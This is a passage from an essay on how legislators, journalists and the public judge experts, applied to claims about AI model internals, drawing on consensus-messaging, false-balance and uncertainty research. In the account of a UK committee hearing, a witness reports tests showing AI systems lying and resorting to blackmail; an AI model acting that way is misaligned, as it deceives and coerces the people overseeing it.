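This effect should be weaker on questions where people have no settled view, and few voters have one about the neurons of a language model. But ministers who have spent a year promoting AI, or campaigners who have spent a year warning about it, may well judge a specialist by whether she agrees with them.

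Anderson knew of this research when she argued that citizens can judge experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she says that many Americans have the ability but seem disinclined to use it. She blames irresponsible news media, social circles divided by party, and cultural cognition, the tendency to assess risks in line with one's values. If she is right, people should judge experts better when they have a reason to be accurate. Levy's argument implies that motivation alone would not help much.

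Van der Linden (2017) criticises Kahan's group in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* He argues that their theory also predicted that telling people about a scientific consensus would only polarise them further, and that this prediction has largely failed.

### Irrelevant details that make bad explanations convincing

People may also misjudge an expert because the explanation sounds scientific. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described psychological findings to 81 adults with no training in neuroscience and asked them to rate explanations of those findings from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what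 others know, which only restates the finding. Half the participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, although these details added nothing to the argument.

Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from about −0.7 to about +0.2, and hardly affected the ratings of good ones. Participants still preferred the good explanations, but by roughly half as much. Experts were not misled in this way, but students taking an introductory neuroscience course were, so a little training may not protect a legislator.

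Later studies mostly support the finding, though the effect is modest. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated it in 2015. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tested the related claim that pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive, and found little or no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In 2024 Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect. It was larger for people's satisfaction with an explanation than for how convincing they found it or for their verdicts as mock jurors.

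*The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) reports that people preferred explanations that mentioned a more basic science, even when it was irrelevant. Adding chemistry, for example, could make a biological explanation more appealing. The same preference may affect how people judge claims about AI internals. These claims often explain a chatbot's behaviour by referring to neurons or features, and listeners may feel that they have learned the cause.

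A small experiment on software suggests the same. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a program that recommended meals. Some saw real explanations of the recommendations, some saw explanations with no content, and some saw none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, though with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. A closer parallel to Weisberg's experiment would add a true but irrelevant sentence about neurons to a bad explanation of a model's mistake.

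A committee can make a similar comparison itself by deleting the technical sentence from a witness's statement and checking which conclusions no longer follow. If they all still follow, the sentence probably wasn't supporting any of them. In the Russian case, by contrast, if Anthropic's researchers had left out the activations, they could not have explained how they knew where to look in the training data.

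### What people notice and what they can learn

People notice more about an expert than whether the expert agrees with them. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2015) developed a questionnaire that asks people to rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposites, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The ratings from 237 people, and then from another 345, fell into three groups: expertise, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards others). In an experiment with 137 people, the researchers varied what participants read about an expert, and the ratings on all three changed.

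So people can tell a knowledgeable expert from one who means well, which is roughly the kind of distinction Anderson and Guerrero want them to make. But the questionnaire measures how trustworthy an expert seems, so a skilled deceiver could get high ratings on all three qualities.

Researchers can more directly score how well people check sources. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, a large society, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group whose founders had left the Academy over its support for adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half the historians and about a fifth of the students did.

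The historians and students mostly stayed on each page and studied its design, references and official-sounding name. The fact-checkers soon left and searched for what others said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. This approach is a good answer to part of Levy's objection, because the fact-checkers weren't paediatricians and didn't need to settle any medical question to find out who was behind each site.

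Schools can teach students to judge online sources better. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) compared 271 high-school students whose teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on checking sources with 228 similar students who had their usual classes. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so the teachers or schools may account for some of the difference.

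Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments in which 5,387 people judged whether social media posts about science were valid. Some saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading, and some could earn money for correct answers. The payments improved accuracy overall, which supports Anderson's view that many people have abilities they don't use. The pop-up helped when people didn't know the source, which would often be the case for a legislator hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

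In five experiments, Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. The risk is greater with new claims, because the first pages to appear may just repeat them. An official who looked up the Andreessen Horowitz letter on the day it came out would have found few replies. Looking up what interpretability researchers had already written would have been more useful than searching for the claim.

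Fact-checkers also get practice that legislators lack. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (2024), a chapter on the psychology of expertise, argues that people become true experts only where signs reliably predict outcomes and where they get fast, accurate feedback over a long period. A fact-checker who trusts the wrong site may find out the same day, while a legislator who trusts the wrong witness may never find out. Specialists' opinions on hidden dangers in AI models call for caution for the same reason, since specialists seldom learn whether they missed a danger, except in blind audits.

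### How legislators respond to evidence

Legislators differ from most members of the public in that they have staff, and voters may punish them for a bad decision. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what gets legislators' attention. Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed 7,355 US state legislators either a story about AI, expert information, or, for comparison, a description of the think tank. They then recorded who opened links or signed up for a webinar.

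The stories and the expert information drew about equal engagement, and both drew more than the description did. This is slightly worrying on a technical subject, because a vivid story may describe an atypical failure. But a legislator who clicks on a story is showing interest, not necessarily belief, and may go on to read the evidence.

Nathan Lee studied belief more directly in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022). He surveyed state and local policymakers across the US and gave them established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans better and some Democrats. He compared policymakers who had seen a finding with those who hadn't, and the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Policymakers' beliefs moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

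Danish politicians did worse in a study by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019). The researchers gave 954 of them figures comparing public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation, and their views influenced their interpretations more when they were given more evidence. Lee told policymakers what experts had found, while the Danish politicians had to interpret figures themselves. Politicians may therefore use a clear expert finding better than raw evidence, which supports using panels.

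Politicians didn't have to choose between experts in either study. Lee's results suggest that legislators would accept the narrow consensus that nobody has a full account of any leading model, if someone presented it plainly. But we can't infer from those results whom legislators would believe if Cammarata and Hilton gave competing testimony.

### Two professors before a committee

On 17 December 2025, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two professors who disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants governments to ban it. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, studies how AI affects work and education. The transcript is titled *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

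Sir Desmond Swayne, an MP, had been sent *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky, whom he called "someone I have never heard of". He asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and recommended the book. Mollick said four or five, but told the members not to "let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s". Yampolskiy later said their average was around eight, though neither had given a rating close to that.

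The members did ask some good questions. Lord Murray, for example, asked how certain the witnesses were of their forecasts. Yampolskiy cited prediction markets that expected AI to match human ability between 2027 and 2030, and put the chance of mass automation in roughly that period at about 90 percent. Anyone will be able to check whether this happens. Mollick declined to put a number on the risk from superintelligence, saying he lacked the knowledge, and had also told the committee that he was no expert on regulation. The chair praised his candour. These admissions were useful because they showed when to rely on him. By his own account, he was a better guide to AI's effects on jobs and schools than to the chance of catastrophe.

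However, the members rarely asked one witness to answer the other. Mollick said he was more sceptical than Yampolskiy that anyone would develop superintelligence, and nobody asked why. Yampolskiy said that tests had shown existing systems lying and resorting to blackmail. Baroness Lawrence called this "scary stuff", but nobody asked how the tests worked or whether Mollick interpreted the results the same way. Goldman's novice would have learned more from hearing one witness answer the other on any of these points than from both ratings.

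An earlier hearing shows how easily a committee can invite disagreement. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted to avoid four separate explanations of what a language model is, so she asked whether anyone disagreed with the first witness's account. Nobody did. Lord Hall then asked what was hype. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, said AI was more underhyped than overhyped, because the computing power given to models had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. Ben Brooks of Stability AI replied that the focus on computing power overlooked the spread of open models. Members could then pursue that disagreement, bearing in mind that Brooks's company published open models.

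The Joint Committee on Human Rights paid more attention to witnesses' interests at its next hearing on AI, recorded in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The chair began by asking all three witnesses how they were funded. James Drayson, who runs a small AI company, disclosed that its chairman sat in the House of Lords, and Baroness Kennedy added that the chairman was Drayson's father.

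Another witness, Iulian Serban, told the members that today's language models are "brittle black boxes that we do not fully understand". He works for LawZero, a nonprofit that is building what it hopes will be a safer kind of AI, so the claim helps to justify its work. The claim also matches the narrow consensus among specialists, and the members had good reason to accept it. But they shouldn't have counted it as independent of the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio, who chairs the report, founded LawZero and taught Serban.

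### Whether an AI system could judge instead

A legislator who doubts her own judgement might ask an AI system which expert to believe, since it could read every paper the witnesses cite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four rating each one. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

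The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose it 77 percent of the time. The other models' scores could have come from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

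These results don't show that the models were wrong and the researchers right. The answer counted as correct was whichever proposal one confident researcher preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. The researchers could also talk to each other, but the models could not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

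The researchers' own disagreement matters just as much for a non-expert. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Talking did not increase overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards, but it seems to have made their confidence more informative. When researchers still felt strongly confident after talking, colleagues from a different pair agreed with them 68 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they felt strongly confident beforehand. There were few such judgements, but an official who consults two specialists could let them talk first and then ask each separately how sure they are.

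AI does much better on research tasks where results provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments, see the results and try again on eight problems in AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline combining the best human attempt at each problem, and needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Deciding which expert to believe about a hidden danger is closer to the tasks on which models did worse, because there is no result to correct a bad choice.

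An AI system can still help with lateral reading by finding out who has replied to a claim and whether the speaker has answered. A member of staff can check the links. In the TASTE results, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of two proposals. If an office does ask for a verdict, it should therefore submit the experts' statements in both orders, without names, and ignore any verdict that changes. It should also ask models from rival companies, particularly when the dispute concerns a claim by the company whose model it normally uses.

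## Whether reports of agreement help: evidence from climate and vaccines

Telling non-experts what most specialists think would spare them from judging experts one by one. Psychologists have tested this for more than a decade, mainly on climate change. Their experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. People may learn how many specialists agree without changing their own beliefs, and may change their beliefs without supporting a different policy or acting differently.

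### Where the 97 percent figure comes from

The best-known report of agreement is that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. Much of its fame comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), which counted papers rather than scientists. Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011 by what each implied about the cause. Of these, 66.4 percent took no position, 32.6 percent endorsed human causation, 0.7 percent rejected it and 0.3 percent were uncertain. Cook and colleagues left out the abstracts that took no position, which makes the share endorsing human causation 32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3), or about 97 percent.

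Only a third of the abstracts endorsed the consensus, and some critics object to the study on those grounds. But an abstract that takes no position isn't evidence of dissent, because a paper on sea ice, for example, may have no reason to mention what causes warming. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, a smaller share took no position, and 97.2 percent of the rest endorsed human causation. If many of the neutral abstracts had come from doubters, this percentage should have been lower, although the scientists who replied may not have been typical.

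The economist Richard Tol raised more serious objections. His re-analysis, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, concludes that the 97 percent claim "does not stand", because the sample was unrepresentative, many of the papers were irrelevant and the data were poor. In a later *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he complained that Cook's group had not tested whether some raters were systematically more generous than others, or explained how they kept the raters independent. Both are good things to check in any count of expert opinion. But Tol was disputing the measurement, and he has said he has very little reason to doubt the consensus.

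Other methods gave similar answers. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 97 percent of actively publishing climate scientists, 75 of the 77 surveyed, thought humans were significantly raising temperatures. That sample is too small to make the famous figure precise, but it is well established that nearly all climate scientists agree.

### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed an explanation of how such a figure might change minds. Their gateway belief model has three steps:

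1. People hear that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, and raise their own estimate of the agreement.
2. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and to worry about it.
3. These beliefs and worries make them more willing to support public action.

The second step relies on a mental shortcut. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a 2025 restatement, researchers generally assume that people who hear about a consensus take the agreement as a sign that the specialists are right, rather than examining the evidence.

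Van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw some version of the 97 percent message, and an eleventh read unrelated material. Afterwards, people who had seen the message estimated the agreement among scientists to be about 13 percentage points higher than the others did.

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan found much less support for the second and third steps. He compared the two groups' answers after the message, a comparison the original paper had reported only for the estimate of agreement. On scales from 0 to 100, the groups differed by 1.3 points in their belief that climate change was happening and by 2.5 points in their support for action, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs, that its effect on support for action was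 indirect, and that a large replication confirmed the model.

The argument depends on what an indirect effect can prove. Suppose a message raises people's estimates of agreement by 13 points, and people whose estimates rose by 10 points more than average tended to raise their belief in climate change by 1 point more. The indirect effect is calculated as 13 × 0.1, or 1.3 points. The 13 comes from a randomised comparison, so the message must have caused it. But the 0.1 is only a correlation. People who readily accept the figure may also be more open to the idea of climate change for other reasons, and the calculation would give a positive result even if correcting their estimates had no effect on their beliefs. Kahan was right that the first experiment did not establish the whole chain. A larger sample was needed to tell whether the small differences in belief were real.

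### What the larger studies found

Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues provided one in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. To make *d* easier to picture, the last column of the table gives the percentage of the control group, which did not see the message, that the average person who saw it would outscore. If the message had no effect, this would be 50 percent. The percentages assume that answers follow a bell curve.

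| What the researchers measured | Effect (*d*) | Share of the control group below the average recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly changed people's estimates of agreement and slightly changed their beliefs. Its effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from none. A second version, which added that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, was no more effective. The volunteers were not typical of their countries, since 68 percent had a university degree. They already put the agreement among scientists at 85 percent on average, which left less to correct than there might be among the general public.

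Combined analyses of earlier experiments give similar results. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. On a measure much like *d*, a single message raised estimates of agreement by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The results for climate change and modified food were very similar, but the vaccine experiments were too few to support a conclusion.

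Even the large effect on estimates partly reflects memory, because researchers tell people that the figure is 97 percent and then ask them what it is. In the 2015 experiment, the most common answer rose from 50 to 97 percent. Nearly a third of those who had seen the message answered 97, but people can repeat a number without believing it. The smaller effects on belief are better evidence of persuasion, and enough experiments have now found them that chance is an unlikely explanation.

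Overall, the evidence is against the polarisation that Kahan's theory predicts, though some experiments have found it, including one in which Americans with strong free-market views became more doubtful. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found a small positive effect on attitudes that didn't differ significantly by party. Conservatives may resent being told what scientists think, but the messages don't seem to backfire. In the 27-country test, right-leaning people corrected their estimates at least as much as others, probably because they started further from the truth. People may find it easier to dismiss one scientist with an unwelcome conclusion, as they did in Kahan's earlier experiment, than to dismiss nearly all scientists.

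These experiments show people a message without opposition, which political campaigns can rarely do. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested a consensus message with and without opposition. The message alone raised estimates of agreement by about 20 points. When participants then read about a petition against the consensus, signed by more than 31,000 supposed scientists, the gain fell to half a point. A general warning about misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed warning explaining the petition's flaws preserved about two thirds. Most of the signatories had no background in climate science, so people needed to know who had signed, as with the Andreessen Horowitz letter.

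### Doctors' views of COVID-19 vaccines

The best evidence that a report of agreement can change what people do comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021 with help from the Czech Medical Chamber, to which every doctor in the country must belong. Of these doctors, 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines, and 90 percent intended to get vaccinated or already had.

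The researchers then asked 2,101 adults, chosen to resemble the population, to guess the doctors' answers. The most common guess was that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines, and about nine in ten people guessed too low. Most thought doctors were divided, and few thought that nearly all of them were against the vaccines.

A random half of the participants saw three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, their estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccines were 5 percentage points higher than those of the other half. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, the share who had received at least one dose was about 4 points higher among those who had seen the charts. That is about one additional vaccinated person for every 25 who spent a few minutes reading them. The gap lasted until the researchers' final survey at the end of November.

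The result holds up well against the obvious objections. Only 24 percent of the doctors contacted had replied, so keen supporters of the vaccines might have been overrepresented, but 88 percent of Czech doctors later got vaccinated. Participants might also have claimed to be vaccinated to please the researchers, but when Bartoš and colleagues had a different polling company ask the same people, only two gave conflicting answers. The size of the effect is less certain, ranging from 3.5 to 4.4 points depending on which differences between the groups the analysis adjusts for.

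Researchers in Poland had less success. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) found in a survey that people who thought more scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe also had much more faith in the vaccines. The researchers then ran an experiment in which some people read that 97 percent of medical scientists believed the vaccines were safe, while others read that the same share believed in brushing their teeth. The vaccine message raised estimates of agreement by 9 or 10 points but had no consistent effect on attitudes. A second experiment also found no significant effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated.

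Timing may explain the difference. When the Czech participants saw the charts in March 2021, only 9 percent had been able to get a vaccine, and many had yet to decide. When the Polish experiments began in December 2021, vaccines had been available for months to anyone who wanted one, and nearly half the country was still unvaccinated. Czarnek and Kossowska also compared groups of only about 200 to 270 people, so they could have missed an effect as small as the Czech one. An earlier American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), reported favourable effects on attitudes, but its sample was small and unrepresentative.

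The Czech trial also shows that a report of agreement is most likely to affect decisions that depend mainly on what the experts agree about. Someone who wonders whether a vaccine is safe has a good reason to care what doctors think. By contrast, a voter can accept climate scientists' agreement that humans are warming the climate and still oppose a carbon tax because of its cost.

### When journalists make a lopsided debate look even

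Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists helped create the impression that doctors were divided, though they didn't test this. Reporters often quote one person from each side to show that they are impartial. This produces false balance when nearly all the evidence or nearly all the specialists are on one side.

Climate coverage is the standard example. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Newspapers have since improved. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) found that about 90 percent of the articles they examined from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the science accurately.

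British coverage of the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had more immediate consequences. In 1998 a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues, based on 12 children, suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Almost all specialists rejected the link, and the journal eventually retracted the paper, but for years many reports set worried parents and Wakefield's supporters against health officials. *Towards a Better Map* (2003), by Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers, reported a survey taken at the height of the coverage, in which 53 percent of people assumed that the evidence was equal because both sides had received equal coverage. Only 23 percent knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine. In England the share of two-year-olds given the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04.

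Unlike a survey, an experiment can show how much of this confusion the coverage caused. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how many members of an expert panel took each side on various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants saw less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts, and distinguished less clearly between issues on which nearly all the experts agreed and issues that split them. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even when nearly all of them agreed.

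Koehler's result casts doubt on a common remedy for false balance, which is to quote both sides but say where the weight of the evidence lies. Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested this remedy in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022). Across three experiments, falsely balanced reports about climate change lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus, and stating that consensus reduced this effect. A weight-of-evidence sentence is therefore worth including, but Koehler's participants had even better information and the two comments still misled them. Reporters would do better not to build a story around two opposing speakers if one of them represents almost nobody.

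### Reporting without a consensus

Avoiding false balance is harder when specialists really disagree. The science journalist Jon Kåre Time discusses this problem with Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact-checker, in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Reuters Institute, 2025). Schipani calls false balance "old news" and objects to the lesson many journalists have drawn from it, that they should report what scientists agree on and ignore the rest. This works for climate change and smoking, but governments often need advice before the research is complete, when scientists seldom all agree.

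Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the evidence suggested that widespread mask-wearing would slow the virus, some suggested it would have no effect, and a little suggested it could make things worse. Scientists disagreed partly about how much evidence was enough. Some wanted randomised trials in real settings, while others were satisfied with laboratory tests showing that masks stopped viral particles, especially since wearing a mask was only a small inconvenience. Reporters could not have informed readers about masks by waiting for a consensus or by simply quoting both sides.

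Schipani proposes that reporters look at how scientists respond to evidence and to public concerns. Reporters should ask why a scientist favours one explanation over its rivals, what evidence would change her mind, and whether anyone is looking for it. They should also ask which mistake worries her more, such as banning a harmless pesticide or allowing a toxic one, and how she would answer someone more worried about the other. Schipani considers a scientist who can't respond at all "at least partially untrustworthy until they have provided a response".

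This extends Anderson's test of responsiveness to value judgements, and it has the same weakness, because a confident speaker can have a ready answer to everything. It is also demanding for reporters, who must know enough to recognise an evasive reply, though Schipani thinks they can learn this with training. Unlike most citizens, reporters can also ring several leading experts in a day and put one's objections to another, an advantage that Time calls an "epistemic superpower".

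Reporters still need to choose their experts carefully. The science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt told Time that many reporters wanted to interview any virologist during the pandemic. He said many of the most prominent virologists had spent their careers on HIV and weren't necessarily the best people to comment on a new coronavirus. Similarly, a well-known AI researcher may not be the best person to ask about a model's internals.

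### What carries over to AI

Agreement about AI internals would be harder to convey than agreement about climate. Climate scientists agree on a positive finding, that humans are warming the planet, while the narrow consensus about AI models is partly an admission of ignorance. A listener who remembers only that admission may wrongly conclude that researchers know nothing.

Nobody has properly polled specialists on AI internals, so there is no figure to quote, and vaguer wording may not be enough. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* that numbers produced higher estimates of agreement than words did. Landrum and Slater explain in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* that people who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed put the share at around 60 percent, no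 higher than people who had read nothing about it. In another study, participants thought on average that a consensus required only 62 percent agreement. A reader who sees "experts agree" in a story about AI may therefore imagine a bare majority.

A precise survey would fix this only if it found strong agreement. Landrum and Slater describe an experiment in which people who read that 25 or 45 percent of scientists agreed on a claim thought it less certain than people who read no figure. If a survey found that 45 percent of specialists expected interpretability to diagnose most problems within ten years, a headline with that number might make readers more doubtful than no headline. Their doubt could be reasonable if they also learned how many specialists expected the opposite and how many didn't know.

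Until someone carries out such a survey, journalists can describe who agrees and why that is surprising. Landrum and Slater recommend a similar approach for other subjects. One climate message they discuss mentioned that 300 scientists had produced a report and that agencies with oil company representatives had reviewed it. For AI, a reporter could mention that researchers at rival companies and an investor who had claimed the opposite accept the narrow consensus.

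The effect would also depend on what people already believe. The climate and vaccine messages worked best on people who had underestimated the agreement. If most legislators have already heard that AI is a black box, hearing that specialists agree with this will change their views little. It could do more to correct the views of an official who has been assured that the problem is solved. The legislators may learn more from hearing that researchers can trace some outputs.

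Organised denial has so far been less of an obstacle here than in climate science. Fossil-fuel interests spent decades trying to make climate science look uncertain, whereas the claim that the black-box problem had been "resolved" collapsed once specialists objected. But companies that sell AI and groups that warn about it will have reasons to exaggerate, and the petition experiment suggests that one misleading document could undo the benefit of an accurate report.

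Even a well-understood report of agreement would probably not settle what to do about AI. Salvaggio and Amodei, for example, agree that AI models are opaque but disagree about how much that matters. As with the vaccine, agreement should matter most when a decision depends on the fact agreed on. An official about to accept a clean scan as proof that a model is safe needs to know that specialists don't think any current scan can prove that.

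A news story could report the present position fairly in one sentence:

> Researchers who study the inside of AI models agree that they can explain some parts of today's leading systems but that nobody can fully explain any of them, and they disagree about how soon that will change.

The following sentence creates false balance:

> Some experts say that scientists now understand how AI models work, while others insist that the models remain a complete mystery.

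The second sentence would mislead readers, even though a reporter could find real quotations to support both halves. It presents two camps where there is broad agreement, and gives each a position that hardly any specialist would defend. Readers also can't tell which of the six levels "understand" refers to, or whether the "experts" have studied a model's internals at all. They would probably conclude, as many did about the MMR vaccine, that the evidence is evenly divided.

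The first sentence also reports a disagreement, but a real one, about how fast the research will progress. Leaving it out would create the opposite problem. "Experts agree that AI is a black box" would make the specialists sound more united than they are and hide what they have explained.

Quoting both sides can therefore be right in one part of a story and wrong in another. A reporter covering Cammarata's essay should quote both him and Hilton, because specialists have not settled the dispute. She could also ask Cammarata what result would make him abandon his hypothesis, ask Hilton what result would make him take it more seriously, and print their answers.

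## Whether candour about uncertainty costs trust

A story that reports what would change Cammarata's and Hilton's minds also shows readers how much remains unsettled. Many scientists and officials fear that people will mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence, or that opponents will use it as an excuse to ignore everything else the experts say. Psychologists have tested the first fear directly, mostly on the topics of statistics and vaccines.

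### Ranges and vague warnings

The best-known experiments come from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

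| What people rated | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either rating, while the warning lowered both. When the researchers combined four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the numbers, by 0.15 standard deviations, while explicit warnings reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the numbers. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News story saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, some with the range 3.7 to 4.1. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but didn't trust it significantly less.

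*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Early in the pandemic, participants read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly lowered trust in the source. Neither raised trust, so the experiments don't support the hope that people will trust experts more for admitting uncertainty.

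Individual reactions varied around these averages. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants in some earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8 and 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Readers may also keep trusting a number partly because they don't notice how uncertain it is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, people did not consider the number more uncertain. A legislator who trusts a figure equally whether its range is narrow or wide has not really used the range, and may need someone to explain whether it is wide enough to change the decision.

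### What "likely" means

The IPCC, the climate panel, tries to make words as precise as numbers by defining each term as a range of probabilities. "Very likely" means 90 to 100 percent, "likely" 66 to 100 percent, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 percent and "unlikely" 0 to 33 percent. The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree.

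Readers often misread phrases like "very likely". David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the volunteers' answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Giving readers the IPCC's definitions didn't solve the problem. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more. Budescu and other colleagues later found the same misreading, and the same benefit from adding numbers, across 24 countries and 17 languages.

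A researcher who tells a committee that her team is "unlikely" to have missed a hidden motive should therefore give a number too, because one member may hear one chance in twenty and another may hear one in three. But the number needs a basis. If the team has tested its method on only one model, she could put the chance of a miss at 5 percent and add that she has low confidence in that estimate. A listener could easily confuse low confidence in an estimate with a belief that the danger is improbable.

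### Candour that changes decisions

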